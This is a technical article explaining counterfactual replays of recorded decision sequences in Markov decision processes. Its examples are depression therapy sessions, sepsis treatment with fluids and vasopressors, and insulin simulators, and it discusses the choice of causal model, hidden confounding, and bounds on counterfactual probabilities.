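The number of basic operations grows in proportion to n²mTk, where *n* is the number of states, *m* the number of actions, *T* the number of steps and *k* the maximum number of changes. With 20 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and at most three changes, this is 240,000 operations. A program that tried every sequence one by one would have to go through about 847,000 of them and average each over many possible courses of events.

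It would also miss the best answer, which is a policy rather than a fixed sequence of decisions. The record only partly determines the noise, so the replay is still partly random, and the best later change may depend on how the patient responded to an earlier one. Each run of the policy through the replay yields one explanation, which may differ from run to run.

### Three sessions by hand

A made-up course of three therapy sessions is small enough to solve on paper. In each session the therapist chooses either cognitive restructuring (examining and correcting negative thoughts) or behavioural activation (planning rewarding activities). The patient's depression is either low or high. The therapist measures it before each session and after the last, and each low measurement scores 1. In the recorded course, the therapist chose restructuring every time. The patient arrived with low severity,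 relapsed during the first session and never recovered, so the recorded score is 1, from the first measurement.

With two possible next states, the Gumbel-max SCM works like the hidden number in the two-drug example. Each session has its own number between 0 and 1, and the patient ends the session at low severity if that number is below the probability that a new patient would. The patient relapsed in session 1, so its number was above 0.9. In sessions 2 and 3 the patient stayed at high severity under restructuring, so those numbers were above 0.2. Activation would have helped in one of those sessions if its number was between 0.2 and 0.5, which has probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 given that the number was above 0.2.

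| Severity before the session, and theme | Chance of low severity afterwards, new patient | This patient, session 1 | This patient, session 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, restructuring | 0.9 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Low, activation | 0.7 | 0 | 0.625 |
| High, restructuring | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| High, activation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |

The calculation works backward from the end of the course. A patient who enters session 3 with low severity scores 1 for the low severity and does best on the recorded theme, with an expected total of 1.875. For a patient who enters session 3 with high severity, the expected score is 0 with restructuring and 0.375 with activation, if a change is still available.

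The patient is certain to have high severity in session 2. Using the single change there adds 0.375 × 1.875, or about 0.70, to the expected score, while saving it for session 3 adds 0.375. A change in session 1 adds nothing. The best explanation for *k* = 1 is therefore activation in session 2, which raises the expected score from 1 to 1.70.

With two changes, the expected score is 1.94. The policy uses activation in session 2. If the patient then improves (probability 0.375), it keeps restructuring in session 3 and leaves the second change unused. Otherwise, it switches session 3 to activation as well. So even this small case has two different explanations. A third change adds nothing because it could only be used in session 1.

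The finding that no theme could have prevented the relapse depends entirely on the choice of SCM. Another SCM gives the same probabilities for new patients, but in it activation works for exactly those patients who relapse on restructuring and fails for some of the others. The best single change would then be in session 1, with an expected score of 3.64. This is why Lally and colleagues object to relying on one SCM, which here would lead the therapist to change the wrong session.

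### Simulated decisions

Tsirtsis and colleagues first tested the algorithm on invented processes with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. The reward at each step was the state's number, from 0 to 19. For every state and action, they gave one randomly chosen next state a weight of 1 and each of the others a random weight between 0 and *α*, so a larger *α* made the process less predictable. They generated 50 records from each of ten such processes, using the best policy for the process but replacing its action with a random different one 5 per cent of the time.

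The best alternatives improved on every record, and the improvement grew as *k* rose. Tsirtsis and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because the search can always repeat the recorded actions. They also point out that a sequence of actions can look poor in retrospect even if the best possible policy chose it. The gain thus reflects bad luck as well as bad decisions. A reviewer can't take a large gain as a sign of fault, because the replay uses the outcome to infer the noise, and the person deciding did not have that evidence.

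When they raised *α*, the average outcome of the alternatives fell, but the improvement relative to the record grew. The number of different explanations for one record rose rapidly with *k*. Their practical argument for a small *k* is that a person can study one or two changed decisions and judge whether they make sense, but many different combinations, each best for some possible course of the replay, are too much to take in.

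### Seventy-three therapy patients

For a real case, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a clinical trial of people with mild to moderate depression. The trial compared hypnotherapy with cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on patients' thoughts and habits. Of the 77 patients who had cognitive behavioural therapy, they left out four who attended fewer than 10 sessions. The rest attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions.

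At each session the patient filled in the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about depressive symptoms, each scored from 0 to 3. The states were the five bands for the total score: none, mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe. The actions were the themes of the sessions. Tsirtsis and colleagues merged the treatment manual's 24 topics into 11 themes, such as the patient's biography, relapse prevention, cognitive restructuring and behavioural activation. They kept the opening and closing sessions fixed, because their themes make no sense in the middle of a course.

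Each session earned a reward from 5 for no depression to 1 for severe depression, so the outcome covers the whole course of therapy and not just the patient's condition at the end. If no therapist in the data had used a theme with patients in a given band, that combination got a reward of minus infinity, which kept it out of every explanation.

They estimated the transition probabilities by counting moves between bands in the data. For each band and theme, they then added 1 to the count for staying in the same band, 1 to the count for moving to each neighbouring band, and 0.01 to the count for moving to each band further away. Every move is therefore possible in the model, but large jumps are very unlikely unless the data contain them.

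The gain was small for most patients. With *k* = 3, a fifth of the patients had an expected outcome more than 3 per cent better than the recorded one. A patient with moderate depression throughout twenty sessions would total 60 points, so a 3 per cent gain would equal about two sessions spent one band lower. Increasing *k* to allow more changes did not significantly raise the average outcome across patients, and it moved the distribution of gains up only slightly. For any *k* up to 4, there were on average fewer than ten different explanations per patient, few enough to show to a therapist.

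Tsirtsis and colleagues infer that most therapists' choice of themes was almost optimal in retrospect. But the model would give the same result if there were too few data to tell good themes from bad ones. The data had fewer than 1,400 moves between sessions to cover 55 combinations of band and theme. Therapists following a manual also tend to reach certain themes at certain points in the course, and the state doesn't include the session number. If patients improve with time whatever the theme, the model may overestimate the effect of themes that usually come before an improvement.

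In a separate test, they allowed combinations that no therapist had used and compared the algorithm with three simpler rules, which were changing actions at random, choosing the action with the highest expected reward over the next step, and choosing that action only half the time. The algorithm did best at every *k*, by the widest margin when *k* was small. Random changes did more harm as their number increased.

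They also examined individual patients. For one, three changes improved the expected outcome by 9.5 per cent. In 1,000 replays, the changes fell mostly in sessions 10, 13 and 16, counting from 0. At session 10 the patient had begun to get worse after earlier signs of recovery. The policy consistently replaced some restructuring sessions with behavioural activation, especially around that point. In the best of the replays, the patient mostly avoided the decline.

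One of the clinical psychologists who had run the trial told the researchers that this was sensible, because restructuring is very hard for patients with severe symptoms and therapists commonly use activation instead. Her comment is good evidence that the model learned something real about the two themes. It is much weaker evidence that this patient would have avoided the decline, since she was judging a general rule of practice and the researchers had picked a patient with an unusually large gain.

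For most of the other patients examined, every replay did at least as well as the recorded therapy, but a few patients had a small chance of a worse outcome. The changed decisions usually clustered in a few sessions near the beginning or the end.

Tsirtsis and colleagues say more testing is needed. They used one real dataset, a small set of discrete states, and a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. They write that the usefulness of the explanations depends crucially on the Gumbel-max SCM and that others should try alternatives. They also did not show the explanations to the therapists who made the decisions.

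### When the record stops mattering

Changing one decision can leave the replayed patient in a very different condition from the real patient, and the replay has to continue from there. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, object that the limit on changes in Tsirtsis and colleagues' method forces the replay to repeat recorded actions even when they no longer suit the patient. If the therapist sensibly drops restructuring once the replayed patient is better, that uses up a change, while continuing it uses none.

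Their main objection is that the record may stop affecting the replay. The result then describes what would happen to any patient in that state, which they call "interventional, not counterfactual". A clinician who reads the explanation can't tell at what point it stopped depending on this patient's record.

The Gumbel-max equation gives each possible next state its own noise term. The record provides evidence only about the noise terms of states that could have followed the recorded state and action. If none of these states can follow the replayed state and action, the record provides no evidence about the noise terms used in the replay. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the counterfactual probabilities then equal the ordinary ones. They therefore define the record as influencing a replayed state and action at step *t* if at least one next state could follow both that pair and the recorded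 state and action at step *t*.

This definition is easy to check from the MDP's probabilities, but it is only a yes-or-no test, so even a shared next state with a probability of one in ten thousand passes. A replay can also pass without any influence. If the recorded move was certain to happen, observing it reveals nothing about the noise, and the counterfactual probabilities are again the ordinary ones.

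The test would also have excluded nothing in the experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues. Their allowance for rare moves makes every band of depression possible after every session, and in their invented processes every state can follow every other. Yet when the replayed patient is in a band far from the recorded one, the next states the two bands share may be so unlikely that the record hardly changes the probabilities. The worry behind the objection therefore applies to the therapy patients, though the formal test would not detect the problem.

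Whether the record stops affecting the replay also depends on the SCM. Suppose that in one week the real patient was severely depressed, had an even chance of improving to moderately severe, and stayed severe. In the replay, changes to earlier treatment decisions have brought the patient to mild depression by that week, with an even chance of recovering or staying mild. The Gumbel-max SCM gives a 50 per cent chance of recovery, as for any other patient with mild depression. In another SCM, a single hidden number determines whether the patient improves that week, whatever the severity. The record shows that the real patient did not improve, so the replayed patient stays mild.

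Both SCMs fit the MDP perfectly. If a bereavement made the week bad, the second SCM is more believable. Kazemi and colleagues say the problem they found specifically affects the Gumbel-max SCM, and this example shows why. The problem may come more from giving every next state separate noise than from a limit on what a record can reveal about a patient.

Jessica Lally, one of the researchers, said in a news item from her doctoral programme (STAI CDT, *Advancing AI Safety*, 2025) that the aim was to focus on areas "where we have reliable information". That is true of information about the individual. Staying under the influence of the record makes the answer more personal, but it also makes the probabilities depend more on an SCM that no data can confirm. Where the record has no influence, the probabilities are the ordinary ones, which a trial could estimate.

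### Keeping the replay near the record

Hardly any alternative would survive if every step of the replay had to pass the test, so Kazemi and colleagues use a window of several steps. A replayed state and action pass if at least one path from them reaches, within the window, a point where the record has influence. The replayed patient may never take that path. When the window extends past the end of the record, every state and action passes, so a window longer than the record removes the constraint.

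Their algorithm lists the states that could have followed each recorded state and action. It then searches backwards from these through the MDP, up to the length of the window, to find every state from which the replay could get back to one of them. It keeps the transitions among these states, adds all transitions in the last steps of the record, and removes dead ends and states that the replay can't reach. It also removes any action with any chance of leading outside the permitted states. It then runs the dynamic programme of Tsirtsis and colleagues on what is left, with the same limit on the number of changes.

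Kazemi and colleagues tried this on three simulated problems. The table gives the number of states left after pruning, counting a state once for each step at which the replay could be in it.

| Problem | Steps in the record | Window of 1 | Window of 3 | Window of 6 | Window of 7 | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 11 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 147 | 192 |
| Epidemic | 7 | 8 | 43 | 157 | 210 | 19,355 |
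| Sepsis, patient who died | 10 | 11 | 14 | 3,477 | 4,055 | 6,996 |

With a window of one step, only the recorded path remained in all three problems, so there were no alternatives to compare it with. Longer windows allowed alternatives and still kept the model much smaller than the full one, especially for the epidemic. The smaller model makes the search faster.

In the grid problem, an agent crosses a four-by-four board to reach a goal worth 100 points. It must avoid a dangerous square that deducts 100 points and ends the run, and its moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The recorded agent fell into the dangerous square at step 3. With windows of up to six steps, every permitted path led back to that square, so the constraint eliminated the entire possible gain. With windows of seven or more steps, the best path reached the goal and the constraint did not reduce the gain.

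The epidemic began with one infected person, nine who could catch the disease and 20 doses of vaccine. At each step the policy could do nothing, vaccinate a healthy person or vaccinate an infected one, which in this model removes that person from the population. The reward was the negative of the number of infected people. The recorded policy did nothing throughout. For windows longer than two steps, the outcome improved steadily with both the length of the window and the number of changes. Without the constraint, a single change was enough, because vaccinating the infected person at the start ended the epidemic.

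Kazemi and colleagues' definition of influence doesn't support their description of the improved epidemic paths as still highly influenced by the record. The state includes the number of doses left, and the recorded policy never used any, so once the replay uses one dose, it can never again share a possible next state with the record. These paths are allowed only because every path meets the definition near the end of the record, and a longer window helps by letting the vaccinations start earlier.

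For sepsis, they used Oberst and Sontag's simulator. They scored each stay by how many vital signs were out of range at the end, from −1,000 for death to 1,000 for discharge. One simulated patient was neither dead nor discharged after ten steps. A window of three steps was enough to reach the best possible outcome for this patient, because the best alternative stayed close to the record.

Kazemi and colleagues call the trade-off between influence and reward "unavoidable" in the abstract of the 2025 version. It was more severe for the patient who died, because survival in the simulator depends heavily on the first few treatments, and changing those soon leads far from the record. A better outcome therefore required a long window, which allows long stretches where the record has no influence. With a window of three steps, the algorithm left only three states besides those on the path to the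 patient's death.

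## Recorded intensive-care patients and continuous doses

The simulated ward had a few levels for each vital sign, and the therapy patients had five bands of depression. In a real intensive-care unit, blood pressure and drug doses vary continuously, and doctors know things about their patients that are never recorded. Both facts affect what we can learn from a replay of a real sepsis patient.

### Learned rules for treating sepsis

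The best-known learned policy for sepsis, the Artificial Intelligence Clinician, chooses doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built an MDP from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, and solved it for the policy with the highest expected survival at 90 days. They then tested the policy on the records of a separate group of patients and reported that mortality in this group was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the policy would have chosen.

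That comparison is between different patients. If doctors gave unusually large doses to patients who were already dying, those patients would count as departures from the policy and would raise the death rate among departures, whatever effect the doses had. Jeter and colleagues (2019) complained in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the complexity of medical data had let researchers publish such results with little oversight. The developers answered their reviewers with a more detailed account, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The most concrete criticism is still from Ji and colleagues, who traced one aggressive recommendation to six patients.

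Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower decision: when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the drug usually given to patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays dangerously low. There is little guidance on this timing. The learned rule decides only whether to start vasopressin, once an hour for up to 120 hours. Its reward combines survival to discharge with blood pressure, lactate, norepinephrine dose and the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 (none) to 24.

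The researchers derived the rule from 3,608 patients in five Californian hospitals. They tested it on the records of 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In those 227 hospitals, doctors had given vasopressin to 31 per cent of patients. The rule would have given it to 87 per cent, typically an hour sooner and when the norepinephrine dose was about half as high. The odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when doctors acted as the rule advised (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91).

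The researchers found the same pattern across the outside datasets, but the result lost statistical significance when they divided time into two-hour steps, and again when they gave every part of the reward the same weight. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, advises caution because the benefit is larger than expected. In pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The guide adds that some earlier analyses do suggest timing matters.

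A randomised trial can settle part of this. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes such a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. It compares starting vasopressin when a patient is on a low dose of other vasopressors with waiting until that dose is four times as high, and counts deaths within 28 days. The trial does not test the learned rule itself.

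Even a clear result would not settle whether the rule would have saved a particular patient. Suppose following the rule lowers deaths from 40 to 35 in every 100 patients, roughly what an odds ratio of 0.81 would mean over a whole hospital stay. By Tian and Pearl's formula, the probability that a patient who died under other treatment would have lived under the rule is then between 0.125 and 1.

### Recovering the noise from a continuous measurement

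The Gumbel-max SCM gives each possible next state its own noise term, so it needs a finite list of next states. For blood pressure on a continuous scale there is no such list. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, therefore use an SCM with one noise term for each measurement:

next value = h(state, action) + φ(state, action) × noise

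Here h gives the value the model predicts, and φ gives the usual spread around it. Two neural networks learn these functions from patients' records.

Suppose the model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will be 70 after four hours on the recorded dose, with a spread of 5, and the actual reading is 60. The noise must have been (60 − 70) / 5 = −2. On a higher dose, the model predicts 76 with a spread of 4. With the same noise, the replayed patient's blood pressure is 76 − 2 × 4 = 68.

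This works because the equation is one-to-one. For a given state and action, each noise value leads to a different next value, so the program can work backwards from the reading to the noise. Once the noise is known, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one course of illness, and the explanation is one such sequence. In the therapy study, a record only narrowed down the noise, so the replay could go several ways and the best explanation was a policy.

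That precision comes from assuming that the patient in the example would end up two spreads below expectation on any dose. This is reasonable if a persistent infection caused the low reading. But if a bad reaction to the drug caused it, the patient might have done better than expected on a smaller dose, and the equation rules that out.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's guarantee of a single answer fails when there are several noise variables. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez avoid the problem by letting each noise variable affect only its own measurement, although the noise variables may be correlated. They prove that two such models give the same counterfactuals if they fit the data equally well.

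The proof also needs an unstated condition, that each measurement moves in the same direction with its noise under every treatment. Without it, two models can both be one-to-one with a single noise variable and still give different counterfactuals, as Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's pair does with untreated outcomes of *U* − 1 and −*U*. The equation above meets this condition as long as the spread φ is always positive. But the theorem only compares models within this family, and no data can show that a patient's body belongs to it.

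### Searching three million treatment sequences

As in the therapy study, the aim is to find the best sequence that differs from the record in at most *k* actions. Dynamic programming was fast in that study because many sequences led to the same few states. With continuous measurements, almost every sequence leads to a different state.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Their proof uses the old puzzle of whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They construct an artificial patient for whom the action at each step decides whether one of the numbers is added to a running total. The reward reaches its maximum only if the final total is exactly half the sum of all the numbers. A method that always found the best sequence of actions quickly could therefore also solve the puzzle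 quickly.

They use A* search, a standard way of finding the best path through a network of choices. For each unfinished sequence, the program adds the reward so far to an upper limit on what the remaining steps could earn, then extends the sequence with the highest sum. When a finished sequence has the highest sum, the search can stop, because no unfinished one could earn more. The program has to examine fewer sequences when the upper limits are tighter.

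The limits come from an assumption called Lipschitz continuity. If two patients get the same treatment and have the same noise, their next measurements can differ by at most *K* times the difference between their present ones. It follows that the best achievable total can't change abruptly from one state to a nearby one. The most it can change per unit of distance at step *t* is

L<sub>t</sub> = C + K<sub>t</sub> × L<sub>t+1</sub>

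where *C* is the corresponding limit for the reward at a single step, and L is simply *C* at the last step. Suppose the program knows that the best total from one state is at most −40, and L is 3. From a state 2 units away, the best total is then at most −34.

The program computes such limits for a set of reference states, working back from the last step to the first. The reference states are the patient's recorded states and those the program reaches by trying 2,000 random changes to the treatment. For any other state, the program uses the lowest limit that the reference states imply.

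With 25 possible actions, 12 steps and up to three changes, there are more than 3 million possible sequences. The search did about as much work as checking 7,355 of them. In the worst case, it could take as long as checking them all.

The assumption also limits how patients in the model can respond to treatment. To keep the search fast, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez set the limit for h at 1, so two patients on the same treatment can't have expected next measurements further apart than their present ones. This excludes tipping points, where a slightly weaker patient collapses and a slightly stronger one recovers.

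### What the replay found for sepsis patients

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez started with 20,926 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and prepared the data as Komorowski and colleagues had. They dropped records shorter than ten four-hour steps, which left 15,992 patients and excluded anyone who died within the first 40 hours of the record.

Each state has 13 features. Gender, age, readmission and mechanical ventilation keep their recorded values in the replay, so a replayed patient who recovers early stays on the ventilator as long as the real one did. The other nine are the SOFA score and eight measurements used to calculate it, such as platelet count and urine output. The model predicts the score separately, so it can be inconsistent with the replayed measurements.

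The states are continuous, but the 25 actions are discrete. Each combines one of five vasopressor levels with one of five fluid levels, which range from none to 850 millilitres in four hours. The reward at each step is the negative of the SOFA score, so a better outcome means less organ failure over the stay. The method doesn't compute whether the patient would have survived.

On patients held back from training, the model's log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, was 6 per cent lower than that of the best model without the smoothness limit, so the limit reduced accuracy only slightly. This comparison does not show how good the model without the limit was, and even a perfect fit would not have tested the counterfactuals.

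With three changes allowed, the median patient's total SOFA score fell by only 5 per cent, and each further change allowed lowered it by less. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez conclude that most doctors' choices were close to optimal even in hindsight, as the therapy study had concluded about therapists. The same doubt applies, because a model that underestimates the effect of doses would also produce only small improvements.

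For 176 patients, about 1 in 90, the score fell by at least 15 per cent, and the researchers suggest that experts review these cases. In one example, a patient's score fell by 19.9 per cent. The replay gave this patient more fluid early on and later replaced some of it with vasopressors, and the SOFA score was lower across the stay. The researchers call the case anecdotal but plausible, because an observational study had linked early fluids in septic shock to lower mortality. No doctor assessed the 176 cases for the study, so it is unknown how many show missed opportunities and how many show errors in the model.

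### What doctors see and the record lacks

All of this assumes that there is no hidden confounder, meaning nothing outside the record that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. Hidden confounding is a different problem from choosing among SCMs, because it makes the model's ordinary probabilities wrong as well as its answers about an individual.

Imagine 200 patients with identical records. Half of them have cold, mottled skin, a sign of failing circulation that the doctors can see but nobody records. The doctors give most of these patients a high dose of a vasopressor and most of the others a low dose. Suppose the high dose saves ten lives in every hundred, both among patients with mottled skin and among those without it.

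| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with mottled skin | 40 of 80 died | 12 of 20 died |
| Patients without it | 2 of 20 died | 16 of 80 died |
| All patients, as the database shows them | 42 of 100 died | 28 of 100 died |
| If all 200 had received this dose | 60 of 200 would die | 80 of 200 would die |

In the database, 42 per cent of patients on the high dose died, compared with 28 per cent on the low dose, so the high dose looks more dangerous. It would actually cut deaths from 40 per cent to 30. Recording a million more patients in the same way would make the database's figures more precise but would not remove their bias.

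The error also affects conclusions about individual patients. In the frailty model from the two-drug example, anyone who would survive on the worse treatment would also survive on the better one. When fitted to the database, this model implies that the high dose would have saved none of the 28 patients who died on the low dose. When fitted separately to patients with and without mottled skin, it implies that the high dose would have saved 10 of them.

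Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that they assume this problem does not arise and leave it to future work. Kalimouttou and colleagues tried to measure how much it might matter for vasopressin, and calculated an E-value of 1.46. This means a hidden factor could explain away their result if patients with it were 1.46 times as likely to get treatment that matched the rule, and patients without it were 1.46 times as likely to die. By the same formula, ratios of 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

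Those numbers are not large for intensive care. The data lacked the source of the infection and when doctors brought that source under control, for instance by draining an abscess. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's commentary on another observational study, *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, concludes that the severity of the shock drives outcomes more than any cutoff for timing. A confounder of this size is therefore possible when the record captures severity imperfectly.

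The vasopressin researchers also tested whether following the rule was associated with dying in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks, which it should not be, and found no association. This is weak reassurance, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd-numbered blocks, so the test could not have detected confounding by severity. When the researchers added features of the hospital and the intensive-care unit, the odds ratio for the Pittsburgh hospitals was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01.

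### Insulin doses in a simulator

Hidden confounding can't arise in a simulator, because the person running it sets the doses. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) uses a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Every three minutes a policy sets an insulin dose, which can be any amount. The state consists of the glucose reading, its rate of change and the carbohydrate eaten. The reward is highest when glucose stays between 90 and 140 milligrams per decilitre.

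Dong and colleagues measure the distance between recorded and alternative doses by dividing each change by the size of the recorded dose, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and adding up the results. Counting changed actions would make little sense here, since a policy could alter every dose by a trivial amount. They then train one new policy for a whole set of recorded hours to maximise the total reward minus this distance. The user can also fix some doses in advance, such as 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100. In their example, the total reward was 12.8 points for the recorded hour and 13.7 for an alternative with a distance of 1.13.

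Dong and colleagues use "counterfactual" to mean a new run from the same starting state that earns a higher reward. They say an advantage of their method is that it needs no causal model. But the simulator samples new chance events instead of reusing those of the recorded hour, so the result is interventional.

AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary by Dong, reports that the method found better alternatives in "over 50–80%" of test cases. A case counted as a success if any of ten runs beat the recorded outcome, so one lucky run could be enough. In a second test, on landing a simulated spacecraft, Dong and colleagues reran the original policy without further training. It beat its own recorded outcome in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for the new policy.

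A simulator could answer the individual question exactly for a virtual patient. The programmer would save the random numbers used in the recorded hour, along with the meals and the insulin still in the patient's body from earlier doses, and rerun the hour with different doses. They would not have to infer the noise or choose an SCM, because the program is itself an SCM. The answer's accuracy for a real patient would depend on how well the simulator matched that person's body.

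### Checking a simulator against patients' records

Developers of physiology simulators have usually checked them against published values and expert opinion. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, ask what patients' records can add. They call a simulator correct if, for every starting condition and every sequence of treatments, it produces the same distribution of outcomes as reality would. A simulator could meet this standard and still be wrong about what would have happened to a particular patient.

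Records can show that a simulator is wrong, but even infinitely many records can't show that it is correct unless one assumes there is no hidden confounding. Cornish and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for randomised trials and some engineering systems, but rarely for ordinary hospital data.

Of the 200 patients above, 100 received the high dose, and 42 of them died. If the other 100 had received it too, anywhere from none to all of them could have died, so the overall death rate would have been between 21 and 71 per cent, whatever the doctors saw at the bedside. A simulator that predicts 15 per cent must therefore be wrong, but one that predicts 42 per cent, the misleading figure in the database, passes the test even though the true rate is 30 per cent.

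The economist Charles Manski published limits of this kind in 1990. They are wider when a smaller share of patients received the treatment. In this example half of the patients received it, so the limits span half the possible range. Few patients receive any particular sequence of many doses, so the limits for long sequences are often too wide to be useful.

Cornish and colleagues narrow these limits by looking at patients whose condition along the way made the sequence a likely choice. Once a doctor departs from the sequence, the record no longer shows how that patient would have looked under it, so they check each patient's condition only up to that point. They prove that the resulting limits are valid and that nobody can tighten them without further assumptions. The method has to group patients by ranges, such as blood pressure above a certain level, because the records in general give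 no useful limits for one exact value of a continuous measurement.

They applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body that can model sepsis. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) includes the same case study and gives the details. The data were 11,677 sepsis records from MIMIC-III with 17 features, and the treatments were fluids and vasopressors, grouped into levels as in the AI Clinician. For each physiological quantity, the researchers counted how many of the simulator's predictions fell outside the limits by more than sampling error could explain, once with their own limits and once with Manski's.

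Cornish and colleagues report that the limits became substantially more informative when they took account of patients' condition during treatment. Each failure identifies a kind of patient and a course of treatment for which the simulator's output is unreliable, so its developers know where to look. Predictions that pass could still be wrong, because hidden confounding can conceal an error, as it does for the simulator that predicts 42 per cent. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) has since examined the same engine for further weaknesses.

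## Bounds that hold for every compatible causal model

The replays of sepsis and therapy patients gave definite probabilities because someone had chosen a particular SCM. Lally and colleagues instead calculate, for each step of a record, the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that any SCM compatible with the MDP could give. They then look for the treatment that would have done best in the worst case within these bounds. They assume that the MDP's probabilities are known exactly and that there is no hidden confounder, so the only uncertainty left is about the causal model.

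### A type for every possible patient

Four types of patient were enough for two drugs and two outcomes. In an MDP, a type has to specify where the patient would go from every state under every action, because a replay could reach any of these combinations. With *n* states and *m* actions, there are *nm* combinations, and each can lead to any of *n* next states, so there are n<sup>nm</sup> types.

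An SCM whose noise term picks the type is called canonical. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2022), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, showed that canonical SCMs can reproduce every possible set of counterfactual probabilities for any causal diagram whose variables take finitely many values. Earlier researchers had algorithms for deciding whether data determine the answer to a counterfactual question, and they had bounds for particular diagrams, but they had no systematic way to bound the answer that worked for every question and every diagram.

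Balke and Pearl's linear programme also works for an MDP, with the shares of these types as the unknowns. For each state, action and next state, the shares of the types that make that move must add up to the MDP's probability of that move. The counterfactual probability is the share of patients who would make both the recorded move and the alternative one, divided by the share who would make the recorded move.

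The difficulty is the number of types. A four-by-four grid with four possible moves has 16<sup>64</sup> types, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. For Oberst and Sontag's full sepsis simulator, with 1,440 states and eight actions, the number of types has more than 36,000 digits. No computer could list the unknowns, so most researchers use approximations.

### From a linear programme to a formula

Lally and colleagues prove that for an MDP the programme always reduces to a few short formulas. Suppose 100 patients are sorted by where they go from the recorded state under the recorded action, and each group is then divided by where its members would go from the replayed state under the replayed action. Dividing the groups again by any other combination of state and action doesn't change the totals already fixed, so the answer depends only on the transition probabilities for the recorded state and action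 and for the replayed state and action.

If the replay is in the recorded state and takes the recorded action, the same noise must produce the recorded next state, so that state has probability 1.

Suppose instead that no state could follow both the recorded pair and the replayed pair, so their outcomes are disjoint. Let *q* be the MDP's probability of the recorded move and *p* its probability of the move in question. The limits on the counterfactual probability are:

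- highest: *p*/*q*, or 1 if that fraction exceeds 1
- lowest: (*p* − (1 − *q*))/*q*, or 0 if that is negative

When *p* and *q* are both 0.9, 90 of 100 patients in the recorded state make the recorded move, and 90 of the same 100 would have made the move in question in the replayed state. The probability is 80/90, or 0.889, if the other 10 all made the recorded move, and 1 if none of them did. When *p* and *q* are both 0.5, the two groups of 50 may be identical or have no member in common, so the limits are 0 and 1.

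The severely depressed patient whose replay had reached mild depression was in this position. That patient's chance of recovery was 50 per cent under the Gumbel-max SCM and zero under the SCM with a single hidden number for the week. Both values lie within the limits, as does 100 per cent. A record that has no influence under Gumbel-max can therefore completely determine the outcome under another SCM.

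The ranges widen over a sequence of steps. If a good outcome requires five moves in a row, each with limits of 0.889 and 1, its probability lies between about 0.55 and 1. For a new patient, the probability would be 0.59. If the limits are 0 and 1 at every step, the range for the whole sequence is also 0 to 1, which is uninformative.

For two drugs and two outcomes, these limits are the ones Tian and Pearl found. Lally and colleagues show that in general the limits match the bounds that Li and Pearl derived independently. They also prove that any full set of probabilities within the limits comes from some SCM. A replay needs this result because it combines many such probabilities, and limits on each one separately might otherwise allow combinations that no single SCM could produce.

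### When the outcomes overlap

The same formulas hold when some next states could follow both the recorded pair and the replayed pair. Lally and colleagues worry that the resulting ranges will often be too wide to use, so they add two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability, which lets the outcome change only to one whose probability has risen relative to the recorded outcome's. They argue that stability alone permits strange answers, and give an example with three states and one action.

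From state 0, the next state is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it is 0 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. The record shows a move from state 0 to state 1. Where would the same noise have led from state 1?

Without assumptions, the probability of moving to state 2 could be anything from 0 to 1, and assuming stability does not narrow this range. The Gumbel-max SCM raises this probability from 0.6 to 0.65. But nothing in the record favours state 2 over state 0, since the two were equally likely under the recorded action and neither occurred. The rise is a side effect of the Gumbel noise. Because state 1 occurred instead, the noise terms for states 0 and 2 cannot be too large. The noise is then less likely to outweigh the difference in their probabilities under the alternative action, so the likelier state occurs more often.

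To exclude such answers, Lally and colleagues introduce counterfactual monotonicity, which has two parts:

- The recorded outcome must be at least as likely in the replay as it would be for a new case in the replayed state under the replayed action.
- An outcome that could have occurred in the record but did not must be no more likely in the replay than it would be for a new case.

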